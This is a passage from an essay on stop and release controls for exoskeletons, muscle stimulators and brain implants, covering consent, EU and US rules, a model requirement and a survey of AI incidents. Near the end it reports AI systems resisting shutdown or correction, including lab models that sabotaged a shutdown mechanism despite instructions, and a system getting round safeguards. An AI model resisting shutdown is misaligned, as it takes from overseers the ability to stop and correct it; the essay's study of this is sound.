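A third rule would let a clinician lower stimulation against the user's wish but never raise it. A doctor could then reduce a manic patient's stimulation for long enough to have a conversation. But lowering stimulation can do harm. It left the Dutch patient bedridden and could bring on withdrawal in others. Similarly, reducing the torque in an exoskeleton may cause a fall. The rule would also prevent doctors from restoring stimulation to someone who refuses it only because their untreated illness has returned. And "lower" has no clear meaning when the settings include pulse length, frequency and the choice of electrode.

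The three rules work better if each applies to a different decision. The user's present wish should be enough to stop the device, even if others doubt their judgement. A clinician with good evidence that stimulation has impaired the user's judgement could lower the stimulation for a limited time, subject to the law on treatment without consent, to find out what the user wants when thinking more clearly. The user's earlier instructions are most useful for establishing who may restart the device when the user cannot answer.

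### What users want to control

Most people with brain stimulators do not seem to want full control over the settings. In a 2016 study, Klein and colleagues asked 15 people who had DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about closed-loop, or adaptive, stimulation. Eight took part in focus groups and seven in individual interviews. The review *Using brain-computer interfaces* reports that some participants welcomed controlling such a device themselves, while others had reservations. These included fears that it would distort their sense of self, or that other people would hold the device responsible for what they did. Most did not want sole or primary control and preferred to leave the settings to their clinical team.

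That last finding comes from a summary in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), which also reports a larger study by the same team. They followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months afterwards. They expected patients to want more control over the stimulation after surgery, but patients' ratings of their desired control fell.

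The interviews showed the same trend. Among 39 people with complete recordings, the share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 49% before surgery to 31% at six months, while the share who gave reasons for wanting no control rose from 54% to 77%. People could give both kinds of reason. One participant who wanted control said, "I don’t want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." Those who wanted no control often trusted the team's expertise or worried about harming themselves.

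These figures do not support removing the off switch, because the question was about programming the stimulator, and "no control" still included turning it on and off. Patients may be more willing to leave the settings to a doctor if they know they can switch the device off. The study also covered only one US medical centre and recruited participants between 2009 and 2011, before adaptive stimulators were in ordinary use.

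More recent evidence on adaptive stimulation is encouraging but limited. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (2025), eight patients spent two weeks on ordinary stimulation and two on adaptive stimulation, and six chose to stay on the adaptive kind. They knew which kind they were receiving, so their expectations may have influenced their choice. Researchers seem more uneasy, and 57% of those interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control.

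Small samples are normal in this field. Five interview studies from 2021 listed in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* had 6 to 52 participants, and Merner and colleagues' study was the largest.

### Changing one's mind at the last moment

People can cancel a voluntary movement until shortly before it begins. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Schultze-Kraft and colleagues asked people to press a pedal whenever they liked. A computer monitored their brain activity for the readiness potential, a signal that builds up during the last second before a voluntary movement. When it detected the signal, it showed a stop light, and the participants tried not to move. They could cancel the movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If the light came on later, they started to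 move anyway.

A brain-controlled arm that acts on such early signals could take away this chance to reconsider. Suppose the decoder detects preparation for a movement 700 milliseconds before the person would have moved, and the robot arm starts 100 milliseconds after detection. The person then has only 100 milliseconds to cancel, compared with about 500 if they were using their own arm. The robot should therefore wait a little, or start slowly enough that a late change of mind can still prevent harm.

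When the device starts a movement, the wearer can use the stop control to end a long grip or a slow reach, but can't react in time to stop a very short movement. For example, if the device pushes a finger onto a piano key, the note plays before the wearer can react.

The wearer may not realise that the device is moving them, in which case they have no reason to reach for the stop control. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, used electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) to speed up people's reactions to a visual signal. When the stimulation came about 160 milliseconds after the signal, people reacted about 80 milliseconds faster than usual, and they felt more strongly that they had made the movement themselves than when the stimulation came earlier.

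In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, by contrast, all seven users of an EEG headset felt they had only partial or low control, and they gave the computer some of the credit for the results. Mueller and colleagues note that the timing and predictability of a system's actions affect whether people feel in control. A small light or vibration whenever the actuator is active would help wearers tell its movements from their own. It would also make the liability that Clausen and colleagues describe fairer, because wearers can't veto a movement they believe is their own.

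### Who may stop and who may restart

The table gives a workable starting point. Local law may add conditions, especially for treatment without consent.

| Person | May stop the device? | May restart it? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Always, without giving a reason | Yes, unless the device has a fault |
| Caregiver | Yes, if the user asks or appears to be in trouble | If the user agrees, or under the user's earlier instructions |
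| Bystander | Yes, in an apparent emergency, but not an implant | No |
| Clinician | Yes for a device outside the body; for an implant, with consent or legal authority | With consent, or in an emergency if the patient cannot answer and has not refused |
| Employer | Yes, for a device used at work | No |
| Manufacturer | Only for a dangerous fault, and never an implant remotely | No |

Bystanders may need a stop control because they may be the first to see that a robot arm is pressing on someone's neck. Some people will use the control for pranks, but if the device has a good safe state, a prank only annoys the user and leaves them sitting down. That is an acceptable risk in exchange for quick help. Strangers have no similar reason to control an implant, because they can rarely see whether it is malfunctioning.

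A manufacturer's remote stop is riskier because it can affect thousands of people at once, some of them on stairs or crossing a road. An attacker could also misuse it. For most faults, the manufacturer should warn users and prevent the next session from starting. If a dangerous fault forces the manufacturer to interrupt a session, the device must still go to its safe state and let the wearer out.

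Restarting needs stricter conditions than stopping because a mistaken restart puts force or current back on someone who may have just asked to be free of it. Let *q* be the chance that the user still objects or that the fault remains. Let *H*ᵣ be the harm of restarting in that case, and *H*𝓌 the harm of waiting unnecessarily. Someone other than the user should restart the device only if

*q* × *H*ᵣ < (1 − *q*) × *H*𝓌

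If a wrong restart is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary wait, a carer should restart the device only when *q*, the probability that restarting is wrong, is below 1/21, or about 5%. A carer who sees a 10% chance that an exoskeleton is still hurting its wearer should leave it off. If the wearer can answer, the carer should ask before restarting it, even when *q* is below 5%.

For some implants, waiting to restart is also dangerous. *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women*, an interview study of people with DBS for Parkinson's disease, describes a participant who switched off her stimulator before a heart test. She could not move, panicked and struggled to breathe, and she had to call a nurse before the stimulation came back on. If waiting does as much harm as a wrong restart, the threshold for *q* rises to 50%.

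People with such implants should state in advance who may restart the device, and at which settings, if they cannot respond. The instruction should cover accidental stops and stops for a medical test, but it should not let anyone restart the implant while the patient is objecting. A patient who understands the danger may also switch the implant off on purpose and ask others to leave it off. Leentjens and colleagues hold that doctors must follow a competent patient's will even when it goes against their advice, and the same should apply to this request. Relatives and doctors should know the patient's wishes beforehand, because a record of when stimulation stopped may not show whether the patient intended it. A magnet in a coat can produce the same entry as one used deliberately.

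### Children, people with dementia and employees

Parents usually consent to a child's treatment, but the child still needs a working stop control. A child may press it out of boredom, but with an EMS sleeve or a seated arm exoskeleton this wastes only a few minutes. If the child presses it in every session, the therapist should find out whether the device hurts before a parent agrees to restart it. If suddenly stopping an implant's stimulation could cause an emergency, a parent or carer should supervise a young child's use of the control and know how to restore stimulation, while an adolescent can gradually take over.

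Smith and others interviewed adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder and their parents about how deep brain stimulation might affect personality, identity and agency. They note that the views of prospective patients, especially those of children, have been neglected in the debate.

A person with dementia may forget why they are wearing an exoskeleton and press stop because they are frightened. The device should stop even if it is working properly, because being moved by a machine one doesn't recognise is distressing. Before restarting it, a carer should explain what it does and check that the person is calm. Consent given before the dementia became severe can support a restart only if the person is not resisting now. If they resist every time, they need a different kind of help. The person may also forget that the stop control exists, so somebody has to watch for distress and be ready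 to press it for them.

Employees may agree to wear a device because they fear losing their job, which makes their consent weaker than a patient's. A warehouse worker in a lifting exoskeleton should be able to stop it and take it off without asking a supervisor. The employer may then offer other work or another way to do the task, but must not restart the device while the worker is wearing it. Managers should not be able to see who presses the button most often, because workers may then put up with pain to keep their count low. A safety officer could receive the fault reports without names.

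## Meeting the law and the technical standards

A warehouse exoskeleton, a muscle-stimulation sleeve and a brain implant come under different rules, and no single law requires all three to have an off switch. Which rules apply depends on what the maker says the device is for, where it acts on the body, whether it has powered moving parts, and which countries the maker sells it in.

Rules also differ in how binding they are. Makers must follow statutes and regulations. Technical standards are usually voluntary, but following a recognised one is generally the easiest way to satisfy a regulator. Guidance is a regulator's advice, and a maker may use another method if it can justify the choice.

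### Finding the rules for a device

Four questions turn up most of them:

1. Does the maker intend a medical purpose, such as treating paralysis? Medical device law then applies. US law is broader and also covers products intended to affect any function of the body.
2. Does the device send current or a magnetic field through the skull? The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022) covers such brain stimulators even if they have no medical purpose.
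3. Does it have a powered moving part? The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, then probably applies.
4. Could a failure of its AI endanger someone? The device may then contain a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, recently changed the dates and scope of that Act.

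Several of these laws can apply to one device. Under Article 1(12) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a medical device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements wherever they are more specific than the medical ones. A medical exoskeleton can therefore need an emergency stop under the machinery rules.

| Rule | Force | Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1, medical electrical equipment | Standard | 9.2.4, 9.2.5 | Conditions for an emergency stop if the maker considers one necessary; a way to release the patient |
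| IEC 60601-2-10, nerve and muscle stimulators | Standard | 201.12.4 | Limits on output |
| 21 CFR 890.3480, powered leg exoskeletons | US law | (b)(5)(iii) | Tests of manual override controls, if the device has any |
| FDA guidance on implanted BCIs | Advice | III.A, III.B, III.L | A description of on-off functions; an analysis of single faults |
| European Commission rules on non-medical brain stimulators | EU law | Annex VII, 4.2 | An emergency stop function and automatic deactivation |
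| European Union Machinery Regulation | EU law | Annex III, 1.2.4.3 | An emergency stop, with two exceptions |
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | Standard | 6.2.2 | Emergency and protective stops |
| EU AI Act | EU law | Article 14(4)(e) | A "stop" button or similar procedure for whoever oversees a high-risk system |

### Medical devices

IEC 60601-1 is the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. Clause 9.2.4 lets the manufacturer decide whether a device needs an emergency stop and sets requirements for any that is included. The control must be red, within easy reach of the operator, and able to stop the movement with a single action. It must be able to interrupt the full current, including that of a stalled motor. After a stop, the device must stay disabled until someone resets it with a different action.

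The clause has three limitations for body-worn devices. It deals with mechanical hazards, so it covers an exoskeleton's motors but not the current from a stimulator. The "operator" is whoever handles the equipment, which may be a therapist, so a rehabilitation robot could comply with a button that the patient cannot reach. The clause also excludes the emergency stop from normal operation, so using it to end every session as a test would be awkward. A maker can instead ask the user to test the emergency stop before each session and provide an ordinary off switch for daily use.

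Under clause 9.2.5, the patient must be able to get out quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop. The clause sets no time limit, so the maker has to choose one.

More specific standards add to these general rules. A clause that changes a general one has the same number with "201" in front, so a designer can look for changes to the emergency stop under 201.9.2.4. IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots for rehabilitation, including exoskeletons. IEC 60601-2-10 covers nerve and muscle stimulators outside the body and relies mainly on output limits. For example, at pulse rates up to 400 per second, the current may not exceed 50 milliamps (root mean square) through a 500-ohm test load. This limit prevents burns, but it does not release a wearer's fingers if the stimulator is holding them closed.

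In the United States, 21 CFR 890.3480 sets conditions for powered exoskeletons worn on paralysed or weakened legs, but does not cover arm exoskeletons. The maker must test the accuracy of the device's safeguards and train the user, the clinician and a companion to use every safety feature. It must also test manual override controls "if present", so this clause does not require a maker to include them, although the maker must still show that the device is safe.

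### FDA's advice on implanted BCIs

The FDA published guidance in 2021 for companies planning trials of implanted BCIs in people with paralysis or amputations. The guidance is not binding and does not cover headsets.

The guidance recommends that makers describe how the device turns on and off, every button and switch on the control unit, and all built-in safety features. Its sections on device description and bench testing do not recommend giving the user a stop control. The advice on control units comes closest to doing so. If the implant has a reed switch and a magnet, the maker should test that they work as intended.

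The section on system tests covers devices with parts from several companies, such as electrodes from one, a decoder from another and a robot arm from a third. These parts can create new risks when they work together, so FDA intends to evaluate the complete system. If a maker can't test the whole system, it should explain why, how it will reduce the risks, and how it would trace a malfunction to a particular part. A stop control also needs to be tested on the complete system, because a button that halts the arm may leave the implant stimulating the brain to produce a sense of touch.

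The best argument for a physical off switch or release is the recommendation that the failure of any one component should not create an unacceptable risk. Suppose the decoder freezes while the arm is pressing on the user's chest. If every stop command must pass through the decoder, the same fault creates the danger and disables the stop. The maker then has to show that something else protects the user, such as a force limit or a button that cuts motor power.

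This argument is limited because the manufacturer makes the first judgement about which risks are acceptable, and because a fault analysis does not cover cases where a user wants to stop a device that is working properly.

The guidance also says that companies typically do not need to test whether people can use the device safely (human factors validation) before an early feasibility study. The first participants may therefore receive a stop control without anyone having shown that they can operate it. An ethics committee could ask for a demonstration, which would take only minutes, before the first session.

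For implanted stimulators, the guidance refers makers to ISO 14708-3 for topics such as leakage current, output measurements and heating. Those references do not include testing a control that lets the patient stop stimulation.

### Brain stimulators without a medical purpose

Some companies sell headsets that send a weak current through the skull and that they say improve concentration or well-being. EU rules set a clearer stop requirement for these headsets than for most medical devices. Annex VII, section 4.2 of the European Commission's 2022 regulation lists an "emergency stop function (for example emergency stop switch)" among its risk control measures, along with automatic deactivation when the output, the duration or a combination of the two becomes too high.

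Makers of medical devices may depart from specifications like these if they can show that another solution is at least as safe, but under Article 9(4) of the Medical Device Regulation, makers of non-medical brain stimulators must follow them.

The wording does not require the emergency stop to work without software, so a maker might argue that a button in an app is enough. The same list includes a key or code to prevent unauthorised access. A maker should require the key or code only for starting the device, since someone who has lost or forgotten it may still need to stop the device.

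The regulation covers devices that change brain activity with currents or fields from outside the skull and expressly excludes implants. Electrodes behind the ears that disturb balance are a borderline case. They act largely on the nerve from the inner ear, so a maker could argue that the device does not stimulate the brain.

The rules have applied since 22 June 2023, but makers may keep selling older products for a time if they do not change them significantly. An amendment (Regulation 2023/1194) extended the deadline for makers running a clinical study from 22 June 2028 to the end of 2029, and for other makers from 22 June 2025 to the end of 2028. Buyers may therefore still find older headsets without an emergency stop.

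A separate regulation put all these products in class III, the highest-risk class. A neuroscience company complained, and the European Ombudsman agreed in *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* that the Commission's evidence check was inadequate. The Commission had relied on a list of sources from six member states, mostly dated 2013 and 2014, without checking whether it reflected current research. It also collected public comments for four weeks in the summer without publishing the list. Of the 21 responses, only four concerned brain stimulation, and all four were critical, according to the company.

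The European Ombudsman did not decide whether class III was right, but proposed that the Commission check the recent evidence and correct the classification if the evidence did not support it. The company was mainly worried that assessors and ethics boards would also apply the stated risks to medical and research devices. The dispute matters little for a physical exit. A lower class would mean less demanding checks by outside assessors, but a different regulation requires the emergency stop, so that requirement would remain.

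### Machines in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive with a very similar emergency-stop rule. Several of its less prominent clauses are useful to designers of wearable devices:

- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators (1.2.4.1). If a stop leaves the power on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition (1.2.4.2).
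- An emergency stop may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary (1.2.4.3). This leaves room for an exoskeleton that lowers its wearer.
- Stop controls must also stop connected equipment if it would be dangerous to let it run (1.2.4.4).
- If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe (1.2.1).
- The instructions must explain how to rescue a person immediately and gently (1.7.4.2).

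Clause 1.5.14, on trapped people, is less helpful. It requires a way to prevent a machine from enclosing a person or, if that is impossible, a way to call for help. An exoskeleton encloses its wearer by design, so an alarm might satisfy the clause even if the wearer cannot get out.

The maker of a leg exoskeleton might claim the exception for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, arguing that cutting the power would cause a fall. That argument is weak if the device can lower the wearer safely, because the regulation already allows for such movements. The exception for hand-held and hand-guided machines is harder to apply because it would fit a powered tool better than a frame strapped to the body, though makers could dispute whether a small wearable arm is "hand-guided".

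The regulation does not cover machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This would exclude many prototypes, but not a robot sold for home use. It also excludes some household appliances if other EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including exoskeletons that assist people without a medical need. Clause 6.2.2 of the 2014 edition covers stopping. No equivalent standard exists yet for the AI inside such machines. The EU accepts harmonised standards as evidence that a product meets its law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* notes that harmonised standards on AI in machinery are not yet available under the regulation, although its essential safety requirements still apply in full.

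### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's AI omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

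The omnibus also changed how the duty applies to AI in machinery, since only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to it directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements, including those on human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under the AI Act, though a Commission proposal from December 2025 would treat them similarly to machinery. The omnibus does not apply in Great Britain, according to a government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

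The duty for AI in products depends partly on whether the AI is a "safety component". Under the new wording, AI that only provides convenience, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component, so a maker might describe the language model in an exoskeleton as user assistance. However, the next paragraph includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which clearly covers a model that can make a leg move at the wrong moment. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date these paragraphs take effect.

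Even when it applies, the article does not give the wearer a right to a physical off switch or release. A "similar procedure" can be software. The power to stop the system belongs to the person assigned to oversee it, who need not be the wearer. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system professionally, assigns the overseer. A person who uses an exoskeleton privately at home is not a deployer under the Act, so it is unclear who would have the power to stop the device.

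The preamble to the Act is more promising because it says oversight measures should ensure that a system has operational constraints it cannot override. A hardware stop meets that aim better than any command to the AI, but the preamble only helps to interpret the Act and creates no duty.

### Forty AI rules and few stops

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes to company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Chinese measures and two Korean acts. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean acts concern stopping a running AI system. The others mainly concern suspending a service or ending a licence.

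The count understates how much law applies to physical devices. Perez leaves out laws that regulate older activities where AI is now used, such as vehicle codes, and the survey includes neither the Machinery Regulation nor the rules on brain stimulators. It also counts thirteen similar US chatbot statutes separately, and counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28. Some of the rest are voluntary principles and company policies, which were never likely to be binding.

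None of the forty defines a safe state or sets the order in which to stop the parts of a system. A wearable's off switch belongs at the power supply. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that no AI instrument in force covers the power supply.

Korea's older act allows the head of any central government agency to demand an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Developers, providers and users must comply unless they have good cause not to. Only officials hold this power, so it does not help a user who wants to stop a device on their own. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, which is too late to help a user whose arm is trapped.

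A 2026 Chinese measure on human-like AI services requires providers to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat, and to notify users before a service ends. Advance notice would help someone whose exoskeleton depends on such a service, but they would still need a way to get out of it.

Chatbot statutes in Georgia, Connecticut and Washington prohibit companion chatbots from making statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break. A device that answers a stop request with "Only two more minutes!" would do something similar while acting on the wearer's body. However, none of the thirteen US chatbot statutes requires the operator to end the conversation.

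Governments can also stop a model without considering the devices that depend on it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access did not fully return until 1 July. A wearable that relied on one of them to plan its actions would have lost that function at once. Under clause 1.2.6 of the EU Machinery Regulation, losing a network connection must already not create a hazard. Makers should apply the same requirement to losing the model.

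Other rules cover a person's consent or data rather than what the device does. UNESCO's non-binding 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology supports free and informed consent that a person can withdraw, but it does not specify a switch or a time limit. Colorado, California and Montana have extended privacy protections to neural data. These laws may let a user have recordings deleted, but deletion does not stop the device from stimulating the user.

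### A muscle-stimulation sleeve for learning the piano

Suppose a company sells a battery-powered EMS sleeve that teaches piano. A language model on a server plans the finger movements, and a phone sends the plan to the sleeve over Bluetooth.

The sleeve has no medical purpose, so ordinary EU medical device law does not apply to it. The EU's special rules for non-medical products cover brain stimulators but not muscle stimulators. The sleeve is probably not a machine under the Machinery Regulation either, because a machine must have linked parts, at least one of which moves. The sleeve has no moving parts, and only the wearer's fingers move.

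Because the sleeve has a Bluetooth radio, it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which includes a general duty to protect health and safety. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation also requires consumer products to be safe. Neither law has a clause on emergency stops, so the maker has no specific rule to follow, but a regulator could still argue that a sleeve without a stop is unsafe.

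The AI Act probably does not fill the gap. It treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment of its safety. The sleeve's maker can normally assess electrical safety itself. Under the European Union's omnibus, an outside check of the radio now does not make the AI high-risk if the check is needed only because the radio might interfere with other signals.

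EU law therefore appears to require an emergency stop on a headset that sends a weak current through the brain, but not on a sleeve that can close someone's hand. If the company advertises the sleeve for stroke rehabilitation, it becomes a medical device, even if the hardware is identical. IEC 60601-1 and IEC 60601-2-10 are then the obvious standards to follow, and the language model may become a high-risk AI system.

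In the United States, the FDA regulates powered muscle stimulators, including some sold to condition healthy muscles, under 21 CFR 890.5850. The piano sleeve would probably need FDA clearance before sale. The company would have to show that the sleeve's output is safe, but the regulation itself does not mention a stop control.

Neither market sets a clear requirement for the company, so the company should adopt an existing one. The simplest choice is to treat the emergency stop and automatic deactivation in Annex VII as the minimum, and to build the stop as a switch in the electrode leads.

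### A brain implant that controls a robot arm

Suppose a paralysed person has an implant that records brain activity, and a decoder uses the recordings to steer a robot arm at home. The arm brings food and drink to the person's mouth.

In a US trial, FDA's guidance applies to the implant, the decoder and the arm as one system. The sponsor should analyse what happens if any part fails and test the parts together. If the arm is medical equipment and the sponsor considers an emergency stop necessary, IEC 60601-1 sets the conditions for that stop. A red button on the arm that only a carer can reach could meet those conditions.

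In the EU, the implant is in the highest-risk class of medical devices. The arm needs an emergency stop under the machinery rules whether the company sells it as a medical device or as an ordinary home robot. The control must be "quickly accessible", but the clause does not specify who must be able to reach it. If the implant also stimulates the brain, the rule on connected equipment supports a stop that acts on both the implant and the arm, although an implant is not a machine. From August 2028, the decoder will probably also need a stop under the AI Act if it counts as high-risk.

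The rules are stricter for this system than for the sleeve, but a design could meet them all and still leave the user unable to stop the arm. A maker could provide a button for the carer and a software command for the decoder, and document both thoroughly. If the decoder froze while the carer was in the kitchen, the user would have no way to stop the arm. A head or chin switch that cuts the motor power would solve this for many users, but none of these clauses expressly requires one.

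### A model requirement

A short clause could close the gap in both examples. It borrows the machinery rule's constant availability and the medical standard's duty to release the patient, and adds that the stop must belong to the user:

A device that can move, hold or electrically stimulate a person's body must have a stop control that the user can operate alone, with a movement they can make reliably. The control must bring the device to a stated safe state within a stated time, whatever the condition of its software, network connection, user account and battery, and no AI system, program or other person may block or delay it. The user must be able to get free of any mechanical hold within a stated time, without tools or power. For an implant, the control must end stimulation from outside the body. Resetting the control must not restart the device. Restarting must take a separate, deliberate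 action by the user or someone the user has authorised. The maker must publish these times, the safe state and the estimated chance of a missed stop, and must test them on the finished device with people who represent its users. If a user cannot operate any control or get free alone, the maker must limit the device so that a missed stop cannot injure them, and must require a helper who can stop the device and release the user.

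The clause lets the maker choose the safe state, because the right one depends on the device. It does not prescribe a red button or a particular relay, but point 2 effectively rules out a stop that depends on a running program.

Point 6 is the hardest to enforce. A maker could too readily claim that its users cannot operate a switch, because a helper costs the maker nothing. An assessor should ask for evidence that the maker tried several controls and movements before relying on a helper.

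### The case against it

Cost is the most obvious objection. A plug in a sleeve's cable is cheap, but an exoskeleton might need a two-channel stop circuit, dampers and quick-release fastenings. Testing and paperwork may cost a small company more than the parts. The clause could exempt devices whose hardware is too weak to injure or hold anyone, such as a wristband that only taps the skin. This would also give makers a reason to use less powerful hardware.

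False stops are a more serious objection. The clause does more good than harm only if

*m* × *H*ₘ > *f* × *H*𝒻

where *m* is the number of missed stops it prevents per device each year, *f* is the number of false stops it adds, and *H*ₘ and *H*𝒻 are the average harm from each. Suppose it adds two false stops a year to a leg exoskeleton, and one false stop in 1,000 injures the wearer. That makes one extra injury for every 500 devices in a year. The clause would have to prevent at least one equally serious injury over the same amount of use. For a sleeve, fifty extra false stops a year might injure nobody, so even a rare missed stop would justify the circuit.

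Exoskeleton makers do not appear to publish the numbers needed to settle this. The calculation also leaves out the argument from bodily integrity, and someone who accepts that argument may support the clause even if it causes about as many injuries as it prevents.

Engineers could also object to excluding software, since a certified safety relay that runs firmware may fail less often than a badly chosen mechanical switch, and a rule should not lead makers to replace the better part with the worse one. The clause could allow fixed, independently tested firmware if neither the AI nor a software update could change it. The user's exit would then depend on a program again, though, and an assessor cannot check firmware as easily as a contact in a wire. This exception makes more sense for a complicated exoskeleton than for a sleeve, where a switch in the leads is simpler and safer.

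The last objection is that a fixed rule would duplicate existing requirements. Medical device makers already follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard, and have to reduce every significant risk they identify. If a device needs an emergency stop, the argument goes, makers will discover that through this process, and a fixed rule would add paperwork without making anyone safer. The EU has just amended the AI Act partly to remove overlaps of this kind.

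Risk management is good at finding hazards, but it lets the maker decide whether a stop is necessary and who should control it. The maker can also judge an unwanted movement acceptable because it is unlikely to cause injury, even if the wearer objects to it. A fixed minimum requirement would settle these questions and leave the rest of the design to the existing process.

To limit the duplication, legislators could add the clause to rules that makers already follow. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 and could include the clause then. But its task is to carry over what the AI Act already requires, and a stop that works without software may go beyond that. Even if the Commission included the clause, the piano sleeve would not be covered unless lawmakers also extended the rules on non-medical brain stimulators to muscle stimulators.

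## Testing the exit against known failures

Under the model requirement, makers must test the stop on the finished device. The test should cover the ways stops have already failed. Perez looked for such failures in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI.

The May 2026 version listed 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to work out the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

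Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, about 80%. Withdrawing it after the harm was over did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez's data record no stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system. The rest came from companies, government agencies, courts and platforms.

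According to the coding, none of the 1,213 incidents was impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, one was available. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, usually because no one had the legal authority to use an existing means. In 51 of 64 cases of physical harm, however, someone would first have had to build the technology.

That result is the most relevant to wearables, but it rests on few cases. Eighteen of the 51 involved chatbots and similar systems, which caused physical harm through conversation, such as by giving bad medical advice. The rest involved 15 vehicles, nine robots and nine other systems. The breakdown was also exploratory, because Perez had not registered it in advance.

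The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm would seldom appear in it. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of this agreement is chance, since most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The figures are good enough to show that built-in stops are rare among reported incidents, but a maker can't use them to estimate how often a particular kind of stop fails.

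### Six ways a stop can fail

Perez also describes six scenarios, drawn from research and documented incidents. The last column of the table adapts each one to an EMS sleeve.

| Perez's scenario | Why the stop fails | What could happen with a sleeve |
|---|---|---|
| A trading agent sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations | The harm is over before anyone can react | A finger jerks before the wearer can press the button |
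| A connected oven overheats while the only person there is a child without an account | The person on the spot lacks permission | A visitor cannot stop the sleeve without the wearer's phone |
| An agent diverts power from desalination plants | The plants stay down after the agent stops | The current ends, but the wearer has already dropped a kettle |
| A system gets round the safeguards on a dangerous AI model | The system may resist, and evidence of the danger is scarce | Firmware keeps the current on while the app shows "off" |
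| An assistant drifts away from its task in small steps | No single step seems worth stopping | The current creeps up over an hour |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The pilot could break it off but doesn't | The wearer puts up with a cramp, expecting it to pass |

A stop button does little about the jerk or the slow increase. Both need a hardware limit on the current and its duration, which the maker should test separately. The landing approach is a problem of human judgement. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable approaches, although the rules required them to. A trial in which participants press a button when they hear a beep would not reveal this kind of failure.

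Perez found only two cases of resistance to a stop among 1,213 incidents. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025. Laboratory results are more worrying. In one experiment that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The tasks were artificial, so this percentage does not predict how a product would behave.

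Attackers can also sabotage safety software. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant designed to reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. A sleeve's test should therefore include firmware written to keep the current on.

### The escalator at Davis station

A stop control can go unused even when it works and anyone may use it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Perez describes station camera footage in which people passed for over twenty minutes without using the clearly marked stop button. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten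 days later.

Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before anyone called the emergency services. The video shows that nobody pressed the escalator's stop button during that time, but not whether an earlier press would have saved the man or why people didn't press it. Some may not have noticed the button, and others may have thought that only staff could use it. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the transit authority afterwards reminded the public that anyone may press it in an emergency.

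The same escalator caught a woman's clothing in late July, and she injured her hand. This time the rider ahead of her pressed the button (WHDH, 2026), after a delay that Perez puts at about two minutes. The authority had run a publicity campaign between the two incidents, which may have helped, but the rider was also standing right next to her.

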